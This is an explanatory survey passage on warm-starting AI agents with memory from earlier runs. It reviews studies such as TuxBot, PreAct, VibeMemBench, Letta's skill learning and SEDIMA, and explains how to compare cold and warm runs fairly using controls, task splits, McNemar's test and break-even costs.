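*TuxBot* (Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of retrieved runs affects a warm start. The agent, also named TuxBot, adjusts Linux settings while a service is running, such as how long one process may use the processor before another gets a turn. It changes some settings, measures the result for five seconds and tries again. After 30 rounds, it stops making changes and the researchers measure performance for another 20 rounds.

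TuxBot's store keeps a record of every earlier tuning session. A new session begins without any of this memory, because TuxBot first needs one round of measurements to search the store. It combines these measurements with the goal, the machine's details and the starting settings, and retrieves the three most similar sessions. A language model condenses them into a short text about which settings look promising or risky, and the harness keeps this text in the prompt for the rest of the session. New measurements take precedence over the text.

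For the test, Liargkovas and colleagues chose three workloads and filled the store with sessions from the other ten in their collection. TuxBot could use either the application's own performance figures or only measurements from the operating system and hardware. The average improvements over Linux's default settings were:

| Measurements available | Phase | No memory | Three matches |
|---|---|---|---|
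| Application's own | While tuning | 86.3% | 155.6% |
| Application's own | After tuning | 144.7% | 202.9% |
| System only | While tuning | 101.5% | 143.7% |
| System only | After tuning | 143.1% | 164.4% |

A single match did worse than no memory with both kinds of measurement. It consistently steered TuxBot towards a weaker group of settings, so the results varied little between repeats. A developer who looked only at that consistency might have mistaken it for a sign of a good warm start. With three matches, the summary could keep what the sessions had in common and give less weight to one poor match. But the test can't separate the benefit of having more matches from the benefit of merging them into a summary.

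Five repeats per setting leave some doubt about the size of the gain. With the application's own figures, the standard deviation without memory was 106 points after tuning, almost twice the gain of 58. The gain of 69 points during tuning is better supported, since the standard deviation there was about 55. The workloads were new to the store, but one of them, TPC-C, ran on the database program PostgreSQL, as did at least one workload in the store. The result is good evidence for transfer between related workloads, but it doesn't show how TuxBot would do on a workload unlike any in its store.

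### Replaying a solved task

With the other routes, a model still has to read the lesson and decide what to do at each step. PreAct, a system for agents that operate phones, desktops and websites through the screen, avoids this on repeated tasks by storing a program and running it directly. Li (2026), in *PreAct*, uses the example of adding a contact to an Android phone:

1. **Solve.** The agent completes the task in the usual way, choosing each tap after looking at the screen.
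2. **Compile.** A language model turns the trajectory into a program made of states and actions. Each state has a check, such as whether the "First name" field is visible, and each action leads to another state. The name and phone number become blanks, so the same program can add a different person.
3. **Check at the gate.** The harness resets the phone and runs the new program without the agent. It stores the program only if the program reaches its last step and the benchmark's verifier confirms that the contact exists.
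4. **Replay.** When a similar request arrives, the harness fills in the new details and runs the program, checking the screen before each action.
5. **Fall back.** If a check fails, the agent takes over from the current screen. If it succeeds, the harness compiles its trajectory into another candidate program, which can replace the old one after passing the gate.

Step 3 is an admission gate, a check that a lesson must pass before it enters the memory store. The gate needs the verifier because a program can finish without doing the task. In one case, a program filled in the contact form, pressed "Save" and reported success, but the phone had no new contact. Without the gate, the harness would have stored this program and repeated the failure whenever someone asked for a new contact.

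Li ran each set of tasks cold, with an empty store, then again with the programs from the cold run. The table shows the average number of tasks solved over four or five repeats.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gate on, cold → warm | Gate off, cold → warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 11.0 → 9.6 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 6 | 5.0 → 5.2 | 5.2 → 2.8 |
| WebArena (shop administration) | 12 | 6.0 → 2.0 | 5.75 → 0 |

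With the gate off, warm runs did worse than cold ones on every benchmark. Li estimates the gate's value by taking the change from cold to warm runs with the gate on and subtracting the same change with it off, which gives 2.6 tasks on AndroidWorld, 2.6 on OSWorld and 1.75 on WebArena. The AndroidWorld figure is probably too high, because the cold runs there happened to solve 1.2 more tasks with the gate off, even though the store was empty and the gate should have made little difference. Comparing only the warm runs still favours the gate on all three benchmarks, by 1.4, 2.4 and 2.0 tasks. The screen checks during replay mattered less. In three matched repeats on AndroidWorld, a version with them solved an average of 0.67 more tasks than one without.

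Even with the gate, reuse did not improve scores on WebArena. Its tasks involve finding information, such as the best-selling product, and most of the compiled programs failed when the harness reran them. The gate rejected about 83% of them, and the original harness had no fallback for tasks without a stored program. When Li had the agent solve those tasks from scratch, the warm score rose from 2.0 to 6.25, still below that test's cold score of 7.25. Muscle-Mem, a simpler tool that records actions and replays them without checking the screen, fell from 7.0 to 6.25. PreAct's warm runs also used more tokens than its cold ones, about 65,000 against 50,000, because the agent had to solve so many tasks again.

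When a replay worked on WebArena, it was 8.5 to 13 times as fast as the agent and needed no model call at each step. However, the gate added 162% to the time for solving a task on AndroidWorld and 217% on OSWorld. The first repetition does not seem to recover this added time, although Li argues that it does. Even a replay 13 times as fast saves only 92% of the original time, so recovering the added time would take two replays on AndroidWorld and three on OSWorld, assuming that replays there are as fast as on WebArena.

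PreAct's programs also did not help with new tasks. Li built a store from six OSWorld tasks and used it on 30 others. The agent solved 55.6% of them on average over three runs, against about 67% in a single cold run. One cold run is too few for a firm comparison, but the logs show one way the store did harm. For a task in the email program Thunderbird, PreAct retrieved a program for the Chrome browser because both descriptions contained the words "open" and "message". The Chrome program's checks failed, which wasted part of the agent's budget before it could start the task.

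A better retriever might avoid some of these mistakes. PreAct normally uses a language model to choose the program. In a test with 58 stored programs, the model chose a suitable one 75.6% of the time and otherwise chose none. After Li tuned the threshold, retrieval by embedding found a suitable program every time and rejected all the unrelated requests. But an unrelated request is easier to reject than one that resembles a stored task but needs a different program.

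The gate also needs a verifier and a safe way to perform the task a second time, which benchmarks provide but ordinary work often doesn't. Adding a contact twice does no harm on a test phone that the harness can reset, but checking a program that sends an email or makes a payment would send the email or the money twice. Li suggests checking the final state without repeating the actions, or rehearsing them in an isolated copy of the environment, but has tested neither.

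## Comparing cold and warm runs fairly

PreAct's small gain on AndroidWorld was no larger than the difference between Li's two sets of cold runs, so it could easily be luck. A fair comparison has to allow for luck and ensure that the lessons are the only difference between the cold and warm runs.

The warm-start gain is the score of warm runs minus the score of cold runs under otherwise equal conditions. For N tasks, let w_i be 1 if task i passes warm and 0 if it fails, and let c_i be the same for the cold run. Then

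G = (1/N) Σ (w_i − c_i)

If each task has several runs, w_i and c_i are the shares of warm and cold runs of task i that passed. *VibeMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of 111 coding tasks for testing memory systems, uses this definition. Every warm run is paired with a cold run that uses the same task, model, prompt, tools, container image and resource limits.

### An empty store is different from no memory

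Switching memory off is the easiest way to create the cold condition, but it can remove too much. An agent with memory tools also uses them within a run, for example to save notes before the harness condenses its context. Without the tools, the cold agent loses its own notes as well as the lessons from earlier runs, so the measured gain from the warm start includes the effect of both.

The error could be large. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), researchers copied runs at the point where the harness first replaced the context, then continued each copy with the agent's notes either intact or erased. Erasing the notes lowered the success rate by an average of 14.1 percentage points across four environments, and by 29.4 points in a shopping environment. These agents were specially trained to use memory files, so other agents may lose less.

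The cold agent should start with an empty store but have the same tools, instructions and permission to write to the store as the warm agent. The harness then clears the store before the next task. *Continual Learning Exam* describes this kind of comparison as the way to isolate the value of retained knowledge, but its main results do not isolate it.

### A control with irrelevant text

A lesson also makes the context longer, and extra text can change an agent's behaviour whatever its content. To check for this, a third group of runs can receive text that contains no useful lesson. The *VibeMemBench* researchers used a passage of everyday sentences for three of their models:

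| Model | Tasks solved: cold | Irrelevant text | Lesson | Steps per run: cold | Irrelevant text | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-pro | 67.1% | 63.7% | 67.1% | 50.3 | 47.1 | 47.6 |
| glm-5 | 55.0% | 54.3% | 57.4% | 77.1 | 69.3 | 66.2 |
| kimi-k2.7-code | 69.8% | 69.1% | 74.3% | 56.0 | 55.9 | 53.8 |

Irrelevant text did not raise any model's success rate, so the gains of glm-5 and kimi-k2.7-code probably don't come from the extra text alone. However, irrelevant text accounted for 7.8 of the 10.9 steps saved with glm-5, and it saved slightly more steps than the lesson did with deepseek-v4-pro. A shorter run is therefore weak evidence that the agent used the lesson.

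Comparing runs that use a lesson with runs that use irrelevant text can't replace a comparison with cold runs, because irrelevant text may hurt performance. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) reports a test without agent memory, in which a model saw solutions to unrelated problems before answering. Its accuracy fell by 16.4 points, and 104 of its 192 wrong answers matched an answer in the unrelated solutions. A lesson that did nothing would look useful compared with such a control. For deepseek-v4-pro, the lesson gained 3.4 points over irrelevant text but nothing over a cold start. A developer deciding whether to turn memory on needs the comparison with a cold start.

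Everyday sentences also differ from a lesson in style and subject. A closer control is a lesson of the same length from a different task. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* reports that swapping in another task's notes lowered success by 11.5 points, nearly as much as erasing the notes. Most of the benefit evidently depended on the notes being about the right task.

### The same task, a related task, an unrelated one

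A developer might want to know whether the agent does better when it repeats a task, when it meets a similar one, or when it meets something new. These questions need different sets of tasks:

| Test | Source of the lessons | Test tasks | What a gain could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | Earlier runs on the test tasks | The same tasks again | The agent can reuse a solution, possibly by copying the answer |
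| Related task | Other tasks in the same repository, website or task family | Tasks kept out of the store | Knowledge of the shared environment or procedure carries over |
| Unrelated task | Other repositories, websites or families | Whole families kept out of the store | General working methods carry over |

If a benchmark contains families of similar tasks, a random split doesn't test the agent on unrelated tasks. In WebArena, for example, it would put tasks from the same template on both sides. The split has to assign whole templates, or whole websites, to one side. Developers also have to avoid repeatedly adjusting the store based on results from the same held-out tasks, because the store can overfit to them.

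*VibeMemBench* tests related tasks. Its lessons come from earlier work in the same repository, never from the target task itself. However, the researchers kept only targets for which some lesson had already helped a reference model, deepseek-v4-flash. The benchmark can therefore show whether a lesson that helped one model also helps another, but not how often a useful lesson exists for an ordinary task.

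### Frozen and updating stores

A tester can build the store from practice tasks, freeze it, and then run the test. *EvoDisco* (2026) does this for its held-out tasks, where the agent can retrieve lessons but can't write new ones. Every test task then uses the same store, and G measures how useful that store is.

Alternatively, the store can keep updating during the test, which is closer to how many agents would work in practice, but the score then averages over a changing store. In *Just-in-Time Memory* (2026), the store starts empty by default, so early tasks benefit less than later ones, and a short test would understate the system's eventual performance. The researchers also run tasks in batches and update the store only after each batch. This saves time, but the agent can't apply what it learns from one task to others in the same batch, so the batch size may affect the score. They score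 the runs with the benchmark's verifier but update the store using a language model's judgement, so that the correct labels don't enter memory.

*GenMem* (2026) describes a way to separate the two effects. Two copies of the system start with the same store and process the same tasks in the same order, but only one copy writes to its store. After each block of tasks, both attempt a separate set of probe tasks with writing turned off. Any difference beyond chance in their probe results comes from what the updating copy learned during the test. *ManimAgent* (2026), on agents that make educational animations, similarly tests saved copies of a growing store on one fixed set of tasks.

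### How task order changes the result

When the memory store keeps updating, task order determines which lessons are available for each task. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, reran Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank with GPT-5-mini. ReasoningBank raised the average score from 54.8% to 56.3% in WebArena's usual order, but in random orders it scored 4.5 points below the agent without memory.

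The usual order happens to put many easy tasks first. In parts of the benchmark, the agent without memory passed about 75% of the early tasks but less than 40% of those after number 150. Ye and colleagues suspect that this hidden curriculum helps the memory methods. It also makes a graph of success over time misleading, because the success rate could fall even if the agent learned a good deal. The tester therefore has to compare each warm result with a cold result on the same task.

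Repeating the test in several random orders shows how much the result depends on task order. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across five repeats on ALFWorld, task order accounted for a standard deviation of 1.8 points and randomness in the model's output for 1.1. Order can still affect the result when the store is frozen before the test. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) reports that shuffling the practice tasks changed how well the frozen store worked on a fixed set of programming tasks.

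### A paired example

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once cold and once warm with a frozen store. It passes 40 cold and 52 warm, a gain of 12 points:

| | Warm pass | Warm fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Cold pass** | 32 | 8 |
| **Cold fail** | 20 | 40 |

The 72 tasks with the same result in both conditions don't favour either one. McNemar's test uses only the 28 that changed. If the store made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so the expected split would be 14 to 14. With b gains and c losses, the statistic is

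χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (20 − 8)² / 28 = 5.14

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 5.14 corresponds to p ≈ 0.023. An exact calculation, which is more reliable with small counts, gives p ≈ 0.036. Treating the results as two separate samples instead of pairs would give p ≈ 0.09.

The split between gains and losses affects the strength of the evidence. If the agent had gained 40 tasks and lost 28, it would still have passed 40 tasks cold and 52 warm, but χ² would be only 2.12 and p about 0.15.

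So the original result is fairly good evidence of some difference on these tasks, but its size is uncertain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 2 to 22 points. The result also doesn't show what caused the difference, so the control with irrelevant text is needed. The eight losses don't prove that the lessons did harm, because two cold runs would also disagree on some tasks. The tester can find out how many by running the cold condition twice.

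The test also assumes that the tasks are independent. If all 20 gains came from one repository where a single lesson fixed the build, they would be much weaker evidence than 20 gains in different repositories. All 100 warm runs also used the same store, and a store built from the same practice tasks in a different order might have produced a different result.

A bootstrap is more suitable when there are several runs per task. *VibeMemBench* ran each of its 111 tasks four times in each condition. It then drew 111 tasks at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats and keeping each task's runs together, and recalculated the gain for each draw. The middle 95% of these gains formed the confidence interval. For kimi-k2.7-code, the gain of 4.5 points had an interval from −0.2 to +9.5. The intervals for the other four models that received lessons also included zero.

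When the memory store keeps updating, researchers have to repeat the whole sequence of tasks, because one early accident can affect everything after it. Ye and colleagues ran each sequence three times. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Across two memory methods and twelve groups of tasks, memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases. ReasoningBank's average gain of 1.5 points with tasks in the usual order was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

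### Repeated attempts that share a store

Testers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.4 and k = 3, this gives 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. The formula applies to a single task, so a benchmark score should average the results across tasks.

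Warm attempts may not be independent, because attempts that share bad advice tend to fail together. Suppose three attempts share a store that is equally likely to contain a good lesson, which makes each attempt's chance of success p = 0.7, or a misleading one, which makes p = 0.1. The average success rate is still 0.4, but the probability that all three fail is (0.3³ + 0.9³)/2 = 0.378, so pass@3 is only 0.622.

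The formula can also underestimate the chance of at least one success. If each attempt adds a useful lesson and the probability of success rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and then 0.6, that chance is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.88. This may be a good measure of an agent that retries and learns, as Reflexion's agent did, but comparing it with a cold agent's pass@3 wouldn't isolate the effect of starting knowledge.

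Restoring the same memory store before every attempt prevents what the agent learns in one attempt from affecting the next. *Test-Time Adaptation of Reasoning Strategies with Bayesian Nonparametric Memory* (2026) resets memory after each evaluation run, either to empty or to the same prepared store. The attempts still share whatever was in the store at the start, so the tester has to build several stores separately to find out how often the method produces a misleading one.

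### When the cost is recovered

A warm run may be cheaper than a cold one and still cost more overall, once the work of producing the lessons is included. Let E be the one-off cost of producing the lessons, R the cost per run of retrieving and reading them, and S the amount each run saves by needing less work. The number of warm runs needed to break even is

n* = E / (S − R)

If S is no greater than R, the lessons never pay for themselves through lower running costs, but they may still be worthwhile if they raise the success rate. If an extra success is worth V, in the same units as the costs, the denominator becomes S − R + VG. With an updating store, R includes the cost of extracting new lessons after each run.

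The result depends heavily on what E includes. *Enabling Timely Guidance before Skill Retrieval* (2026) reports token use and running time for 65 warm-up tasks with a method called TipsWarm. The agent used an average of 2.47 million tokens per task, or about 161 million in total, over 28.6 hours. Another method, A-MEM, took 316 hours. TipsWarm's own processing used only about 2,800 tokens, or about 182,000 in total if that figure is per task.

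As a rough illustration, suppose each later run saved 0.52 million input tokens, as glm-5 did with lessons in *VibeMemBench*. This figure already accounts for the tokens used to read the lesson, so it represents S − R. If the developer ran the 65 tasks only to create lessons, they would need 309 warm runs to recover the tokens used. If those tasks had to be done anyway, only the tokens used for extraction would count, and the first warm run would save more than that.

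The saving also needs a control, because irrelevant text alone cut glm-5's input by 0.32 million tokens, leaving 0.20 million of the saving attributable to the lesson's content. At that rate, breaking even would take 803 runs. These numbers come from different models and benchmarks, so they can't predict any real system's token use, and *VibeMemBench* doesn't count the tokens that the memory system itself uses.

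A cold agent with the same total token budget as the warm agent could retry each task or work on it for longer. A comparison that limits tokens only in the final run leaves out this alternative.

### Warm-starting a memory policy on ALFWorld

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues seems to compare warm and cold starts directly, but its "warm start" is not a set of lessons. Their system, MemCon, has a controller that chooses how an agent uses its memory. The controller can retrieve a few items or many, insert a plan that worked before, clean up the store, or do nothing. It keeps an estimated value for each action in each type of situation and updates these values after each task based on the outcome.

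In the warm start, the researchers set the initial values by hand: +0.5 for retrieving items, +0.3 for inserting a plan, −0.1 for forgetting and −0.2 for doing nothing, for example. In the cold start, all values began at zero. A third version reversed the signs, so the controller began with bad preferences. A fourth system used the same kind of memory with fixed retrieval and no controller. The success rates on ALFWorld's 134 household tasks were:

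| Starting values | Tasks 1–30 | Tasks 31–134 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm (set by hand) | 46.7% | 74.0% | 67.9% |
| Cold (all zero) | 33.3% | 73.1% | 64.2% |
| Reversed | 26.7% | 71.2% | 61.2% |
| No controller | 43.3% | 64.4% | 59.7% |

The warm start's advantage over the cold start nearly disappeared after the first 30 tasks, as the controller's design would suggest. With the GPT-4.1-mini settings, each update moves a value 15% of the way towards the latest result, so only about 20% of the starting value remains after ten updates (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). Averaging over all 134 tasks partly hides this pattern, so tests of warm starts should report early and late tasks separately.

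The early difference of 13.4 points is 14 successes against 10. Even if the warm start had gained four tasks and lost none, an exact McNemar's test would give p = 0.125. After the early tasks, the two versions differed by one task out of 104. The results are consistent with a brief benefit from sensible starting values, but there are too few tasks to establish one, and the results don't show whether lessons from earlier runs help.

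Jiang and colleagues came closer to a real warm start by moving a controller that had learned on ALFWorld to ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. The controller scored 39% when it kept learning, against 38% for one that started from scratch, a difference of one task in 100. It also settled after 17 tasks instead of 34. With its values frozen, it scored 35%.

An inherited policy can change what agents do without making them more successful. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026), agents began with a saved policy for choosing which other agents to consult. With the model Qwen3-32B, the share of choices that went to agents with relevant evidence rose by 4.9 points, but the researchers detected no gain in answer accuracy.

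## Measured gains on repeated and new tasks

An agent that repeats a task can reuse almost everything it learned the last time, while a new task may share only a tool or a general method with earlier ones. For instance, PreAct's stored programs gave a small gain on repeated phone tasks and none on new desktop tasks. TuxBot, however, benefited from records of related workloads. Studies with more tasks and more kinds of memory have also found most of their largest gains on repeated tasks.

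### Running the same tasks again

Letta, a company that makes software for agents with memory, ran its coding agent on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, turned the trajectories into skills, and reran the tasks with those skills available. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout.

The method, Skill Learning, has two stages. In the reflection stage, a model reads a trajectory and judges whether the agent solved the task, reasoned soundly and handled unusual cases. It also looks for repeated actions that could become a procedure. In the creation stage, another agent uses this reflection to write a skill file with possible approaches, common pitfalls and ways to check the result. In one version of the test, the reflection model also received the verifier's logs, with details of the errors in failed runs.

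Frontier models almost never complete one of the tasks, which involves compiling Python extensions written in Cython. Without skills, Letta's agent started the build and fixed errors as they appeared, but it missed some outdated references in the Cython files. With skills, it searched for all the outdated patterns before building and completed the task.

Skills based on trajectories alone raised the score by 9 points, and skills based on trajectories and logs raised it by 15.7. Letta also reports these gains as relative increases of 21.1% and 36.8%, from which the cold score can be worked out:

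9 / 0.211 ≈ 15.7 / 0.368 ≈ 42.7%

The percentages correspond to 38 tasks solved without skills, 46 with skills from trajectories, and 52 with skills from trajectories and logs. Letta doesn't state how many times it ran each task, but the exact match to whole numbers of tasks suggests that it ran each one once.

The cold and warm scores come from the same 89 tasks, so the paired test from the previous section is more suitable than one that treats them as separate samples. The paired test requires the number of tasks that changed in each direction, which Letta doesn't give. With one run per task, the standard error of the cold score is √(0.427 × 0.573 / 89), or about 5.2 points. If the two scores came from separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 7.5 points, and a gain of 9 points would be weak evidence.

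Another experiment on the same benchmark gives a rough idea of that number. In *Designing Self-evolving Coding Agents for Terminal-Bench 2.0*, an agent with Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each task five times without any lessons. It passed 52 tasks every time, failed 16 every time, and had mixed results on the other 21. These results suggest that two runs without lessons would disagree on roughly 8 to 11 tasks. If 10 tasks had changed in Letta's test, a net gain of 8 would mean 9 gains and 1 loss, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 solves fewer of the tasks and may be less consistent, so more tasks could have changed. If 20 had changed, the split would be 14 to 6, with p ≈ 0.12. The gain of 14 tasks with logs would then mean 17 gains and 3 losses, with p ≈ 0.003, which would still be hard to explain by chance.

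Letta's result is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn from detailed feedback on a task it will face again. It is weak evidence about new tasks, because the lessons came from the tasks used in the test. Letta was also testing its own product, and it tested only one set of skills of each kind. The next section considers whether verifier logs amount to leaked answers.

Skills written from trajectories alone also cut the cost of runs by 15.7% and the number of tool calls by 10.4%. Letta doesn't report how much it cost to write the skills, so we can't tell when the savings would exceed that cost.

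### Learning from a verdict or a correction

A deployed agent rarely receives test logs, but a customer may confirm that a problem is solved, or a colleague may correct the agent's work. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) compared these two kinds of feedback on 97 simulated banking requests. The agent talked to a customer played by another model, looked up rules in about 700 policy documents, and changed records in a database. A run succeeded if the database ended in the correct state.

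The agent went through all 97 tasks four times, finishing each pass before starting the next. Its memory store started empty and grew throughout. In one version, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. In the other, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. After every conversation, the agent wrote a rule that described a situation and what to do in it. If it knew only that it had failed, it could write down what to avoid but not what to do instead.

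With Mistral Large, the verdict alone raised the average success rate to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The agent without memory could also search all the policy documents, so access to the bank's rules doesn't explain the difference. With the stronger model Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised success from 24.8% to 39.7%. These averages include the first attempt, when the store was nearly empty, so they understate how well the agents did later.

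The corrections nearly give the agent the answer, because they contain the verified actions and the instructions for writing rules require it to copy important values exactly. Even so, most of the hardest tasks remained unsolved. Mistral Large had failed 84 of the tasks in all four attempts without memory. With corrections, it solved 22 of these at least once but never solved the other 62, even though it received the correct actions after each failure. Some of the 22 may have been luck, since it might have solved a few of them in four more attempts without memory.

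Tablan and colleagues then froze the stores and swapped them between the models. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22.4 points with the store Sonnet 5 had built, and Sonnet 5's rose by 6.6 points with Mistral Large's store. A company could therefore keep its written lessons when it changes models. But both stores held lessons about the test tasks, so the experiment measured transfer to another model, not to other tasks. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

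### Games with unfamiliar rules

An agent's improvement on a familiar task may come partly from knowledge the model gained in training. To avoid this, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with hidden and often strange rules for *Learn2Play Bench*. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, while hard work achieves nothing. An agent plays the five hardest games ten times each and the others five times each, and can use its experience from earlier rounds. The researchers repeated this sequence three times, each time starting with an empty memory.

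The comparison included several memory methods, such as Reflexion, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory. One simple method put the complete records of earlier rounds into the prompt. A more elaborate method, EvoTest, rewrote the agent's instructions and a small program that extracted the game's state. The table gives the average score over all rounds and the improvement from the first few rounds to the last few, both scaled so that games can be compared.

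| Method | Kimi K3: average | Kimi K3: improvement | Claude Opus 5: average | Claude Opus 5: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing kept between rounds | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Complete records | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Reflexion | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 40.1 | +8.3 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 37.0 | +4.8 | 37.8 | +0.7 |
| EvoTest | 48.0 | +1.8 | 51.3 | +9.4 |

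Every method scored higher on average than keeping nothing, but keeping complete records often worked as well as or better than the more elaborate methods. Li and colleagues think this is because a summary can turn a misunderstanding into a rule, while the full record lets the agent reconsider it. In a game about making gems, one failed combination led EvoTest to add a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. Agent Workflow Memory uses only successful rounds, which may explain why it did poorly in games where the agent has to learn from failure.

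The improvement column helps separate learning from other advantages. With Kimi K3, EvoTest matched the average score of complete records but improved by only 1.8 points, so much of its advantage may have come from how it plays or from very early learning. Opus 5 without memory dropped by 5.1 points, although an agent that carries nothing forward should neither improve nor get worse. Differences of about five points could therefore reflect chance or changes in the difficulty of the rounds.

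The model and harness affected scores at least as much as the memory method did. In OpenCode, a coding harness that gave agents files and a command line, average scores ranged from 22.3 with GPT-5 Mini to 61.0 with Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5 scored 53.8 there, more than with any of the methods in the table. Qwen 3.8 Max improved most from early to late rounds, gaining 25.2 points, while Opus 5.5, which had the highest average score, gained 23.0.

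Half of the games stayed identical from round to round. In the others, the characters, objects or layout changed while the rules stayed the same, so the agent had to apply a rule to a new situation. Agents could learn more slowly in these games, and the slowdown tended to be larger for weaker models.

### From one programming problem to another

*Designing Self-evolving Coding Agents for Terminal-Bench 2.0* also tested whether lessons help with tasks that come later in a benchmark. The agent worked in batches. After each batch, another agent reviewed the trajectories, without seeing the test results, and revised the harness for the next batch. The average score rose from 65.9% to 70.6% with a limit of three skills, and to 72.2% with a limit of six.

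Memories that the harness always put in the prompt did not help. The agent scored 65.1% with a short set and 60.5% with a longer one. These memories mostly contained advice that the model already followed, such as saving intermediate results. The useful skills contained specialist knowledge, and the agent loaded them only when it thought they were relevant.

Five attempts to build skills from the same starting point produced quite different collections, which scored from 69.7% to 74.8%. A single collection can therefore score several points above or below the method's average. Dozens of designs were also tried on the same 89 tasks, so the best scores are probably somewhat too high. Keeping some tasks aside for a final test would have avoided this problem.

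Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) tested *SEDIMA*, a memory system for evolutionary search, on problems that they had not used to build its memory store. In evolutionary search, a model repeatedly modifies a program, an evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. Normally, a new search starts with no record of which changes worked in earlier ones. Each search in the study had 100 steps.

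SEDIMA's store has three levels:

1. **Traces.** After each step, the system saves the scores before and after the change, along with the evaluator's report.
2. **Insights.** A model turns each trace into a short lesson, for example that storing repeated calculations made a program faster. The lesson keeps a link to its trace.
3. **Clusters.** The system groups lessons with similar embeddings. Each cluster has a representative embedding that gives more weight to its most typical lessons.

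Before the next change, SEDIMA describes the current program and its problems, then retrieves up to three similar clusters and up to three lessons from each. A model condenses the results into three recommendations for the prompt. If no cluster is similar enough, the search continues without advice.

The researchers tested SEDIMA on AlgoTune, which measures how much an agent speeds up numerical programs, and on ten algorithm design problems from ALE-Bench. They compared an empty store with one built from other problems in the same benchmark and one built from the other benchmark.

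| Store at the start | AlgoTune speedup | ALE-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Cold (empty) | 1.67 | 1113.7 |
| Warm, same benchmark | 1.75 (+4.8%) | 1187.8 (+6.7%) |
| Warm, other benchmark | 1.70 (+1.8%) | 1146.5 (+2.9%) |

Lessons from the other benchmark produced roughly 40% as much gain as lessons from the same benchmark. This is some of the clearest evidence that experience can help with a different family of problems, although both families involve improving algorithms through a search driven by a single evaluator score.

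Most of the benefit seems to come from the lessons' relevance. In a separate test on ALE-Bench, the score was 1094.3 without memory, 1102.6 with randomly chosen lessons and 1173.6 with the lessons SEDIMA selected. On 20 AlgoTune problems, the corresponding speedups were 1.61, 1.62 and 1.69. Random lessons are a closer control than the everyday sentences used in *VibeMemBench*.

The cold figures may come from searches with no memory, in which case the gains also include what the system learned within each run. Abaskohi and colleagues say that the cold system could still learn within a run, so that the comparison would isolate knowledge from earlier runs. But on ALE-Bench, the cold score exactly equals the average of the ten scores without memory in their main experiment, which covered five models and two search programs. On AlgoTune, the two agree to within rounding. This would be a surprising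 coincidence, because the main experiment used one run for each combination and the transfer test reportedly used three.

The comparison also understates how much computation SEDIMA uses, because it counts evaluated programs and leaves out extra model calls. A normal step needs about one call to change the program. SEDIMA adds one to write the lesson and another to prepare recommendations, so each step takes roughly three. With GPT-5.4, SEDIMA matched the ordinary search's best AlgoTune speedup at step 55 instead of step 78, but this would take about 165 calls, compared with about 78 for the ordinary search. The earlier searches that filled the store also required extra computation. SEDIMA could still save money where evaluating a program costs much more than a model call.

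### Memory in a real code repository

Coding agents more typically work in a code repository, where old tasks can be closely related to new ones, irrelevant or misleading. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recreated this situation with target tasks from SWE-bench Verified and earlier changes from the same repositories. An agent solved the earlier tasks in chronological order while a memory system built a memory store. The researchers then froze the store and ran the target task three times.

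The researchers removed earlier tasks that revealed the solution to a target task and blocked websites where the agent might find it. Even without memory, the agent solved 93.3% of the 344 target tasks with unrestricted web access, compared with 73.2% when those websites were blocked.

To see both benefits and harms, Chen and colleagues divided the tasks according to the results of three runs without memory. The test included all 133 tasks that the agent had failed at least twice and 50 of the 211 that it had solved at least twice. The researchers then ran the agent without memory three more times to get a fresh baseline. In these new runs, it solved 35.3% of the previously failed tasks. If the researchers had used the original failures as the baseline, they would have credited memory with much of that change.

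The table shows the average success rate with five memory systems, first when the store held only related tasks and then when it also held unrelated ones.

| Target tasks | No memory | Related history | Related and unrelated history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually failed before (133) | 35.3% | 39.9% | 38.8% |
| Usually solved before (50) | 94.0% | 94.9% | 93.5% |

Weighting the two groups by their size in the full set of 344 tasks gives an overall gain of about 2.3 points with related history and 1.0 point with mixed history. This is only an estimate, because the researchers chose the 50 tasks to cover every repository. But it suggests that memory would help less with a developer's everyday work than the results on difficult tasks imply.

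The small overall gain is the net result of larger changes in both directions. On tasks that the agent usually failed and that had related history, 11.7% of comparisons went from failure to success with memory, while 7.1% went from success to failure. Adding unrelated history barely changed the first figure (11.5%) but raised the second to 8.0%. Some changes in each direction would happen without memory too, so the researchers also read the trajectories to find failures that memory had visibly caused.

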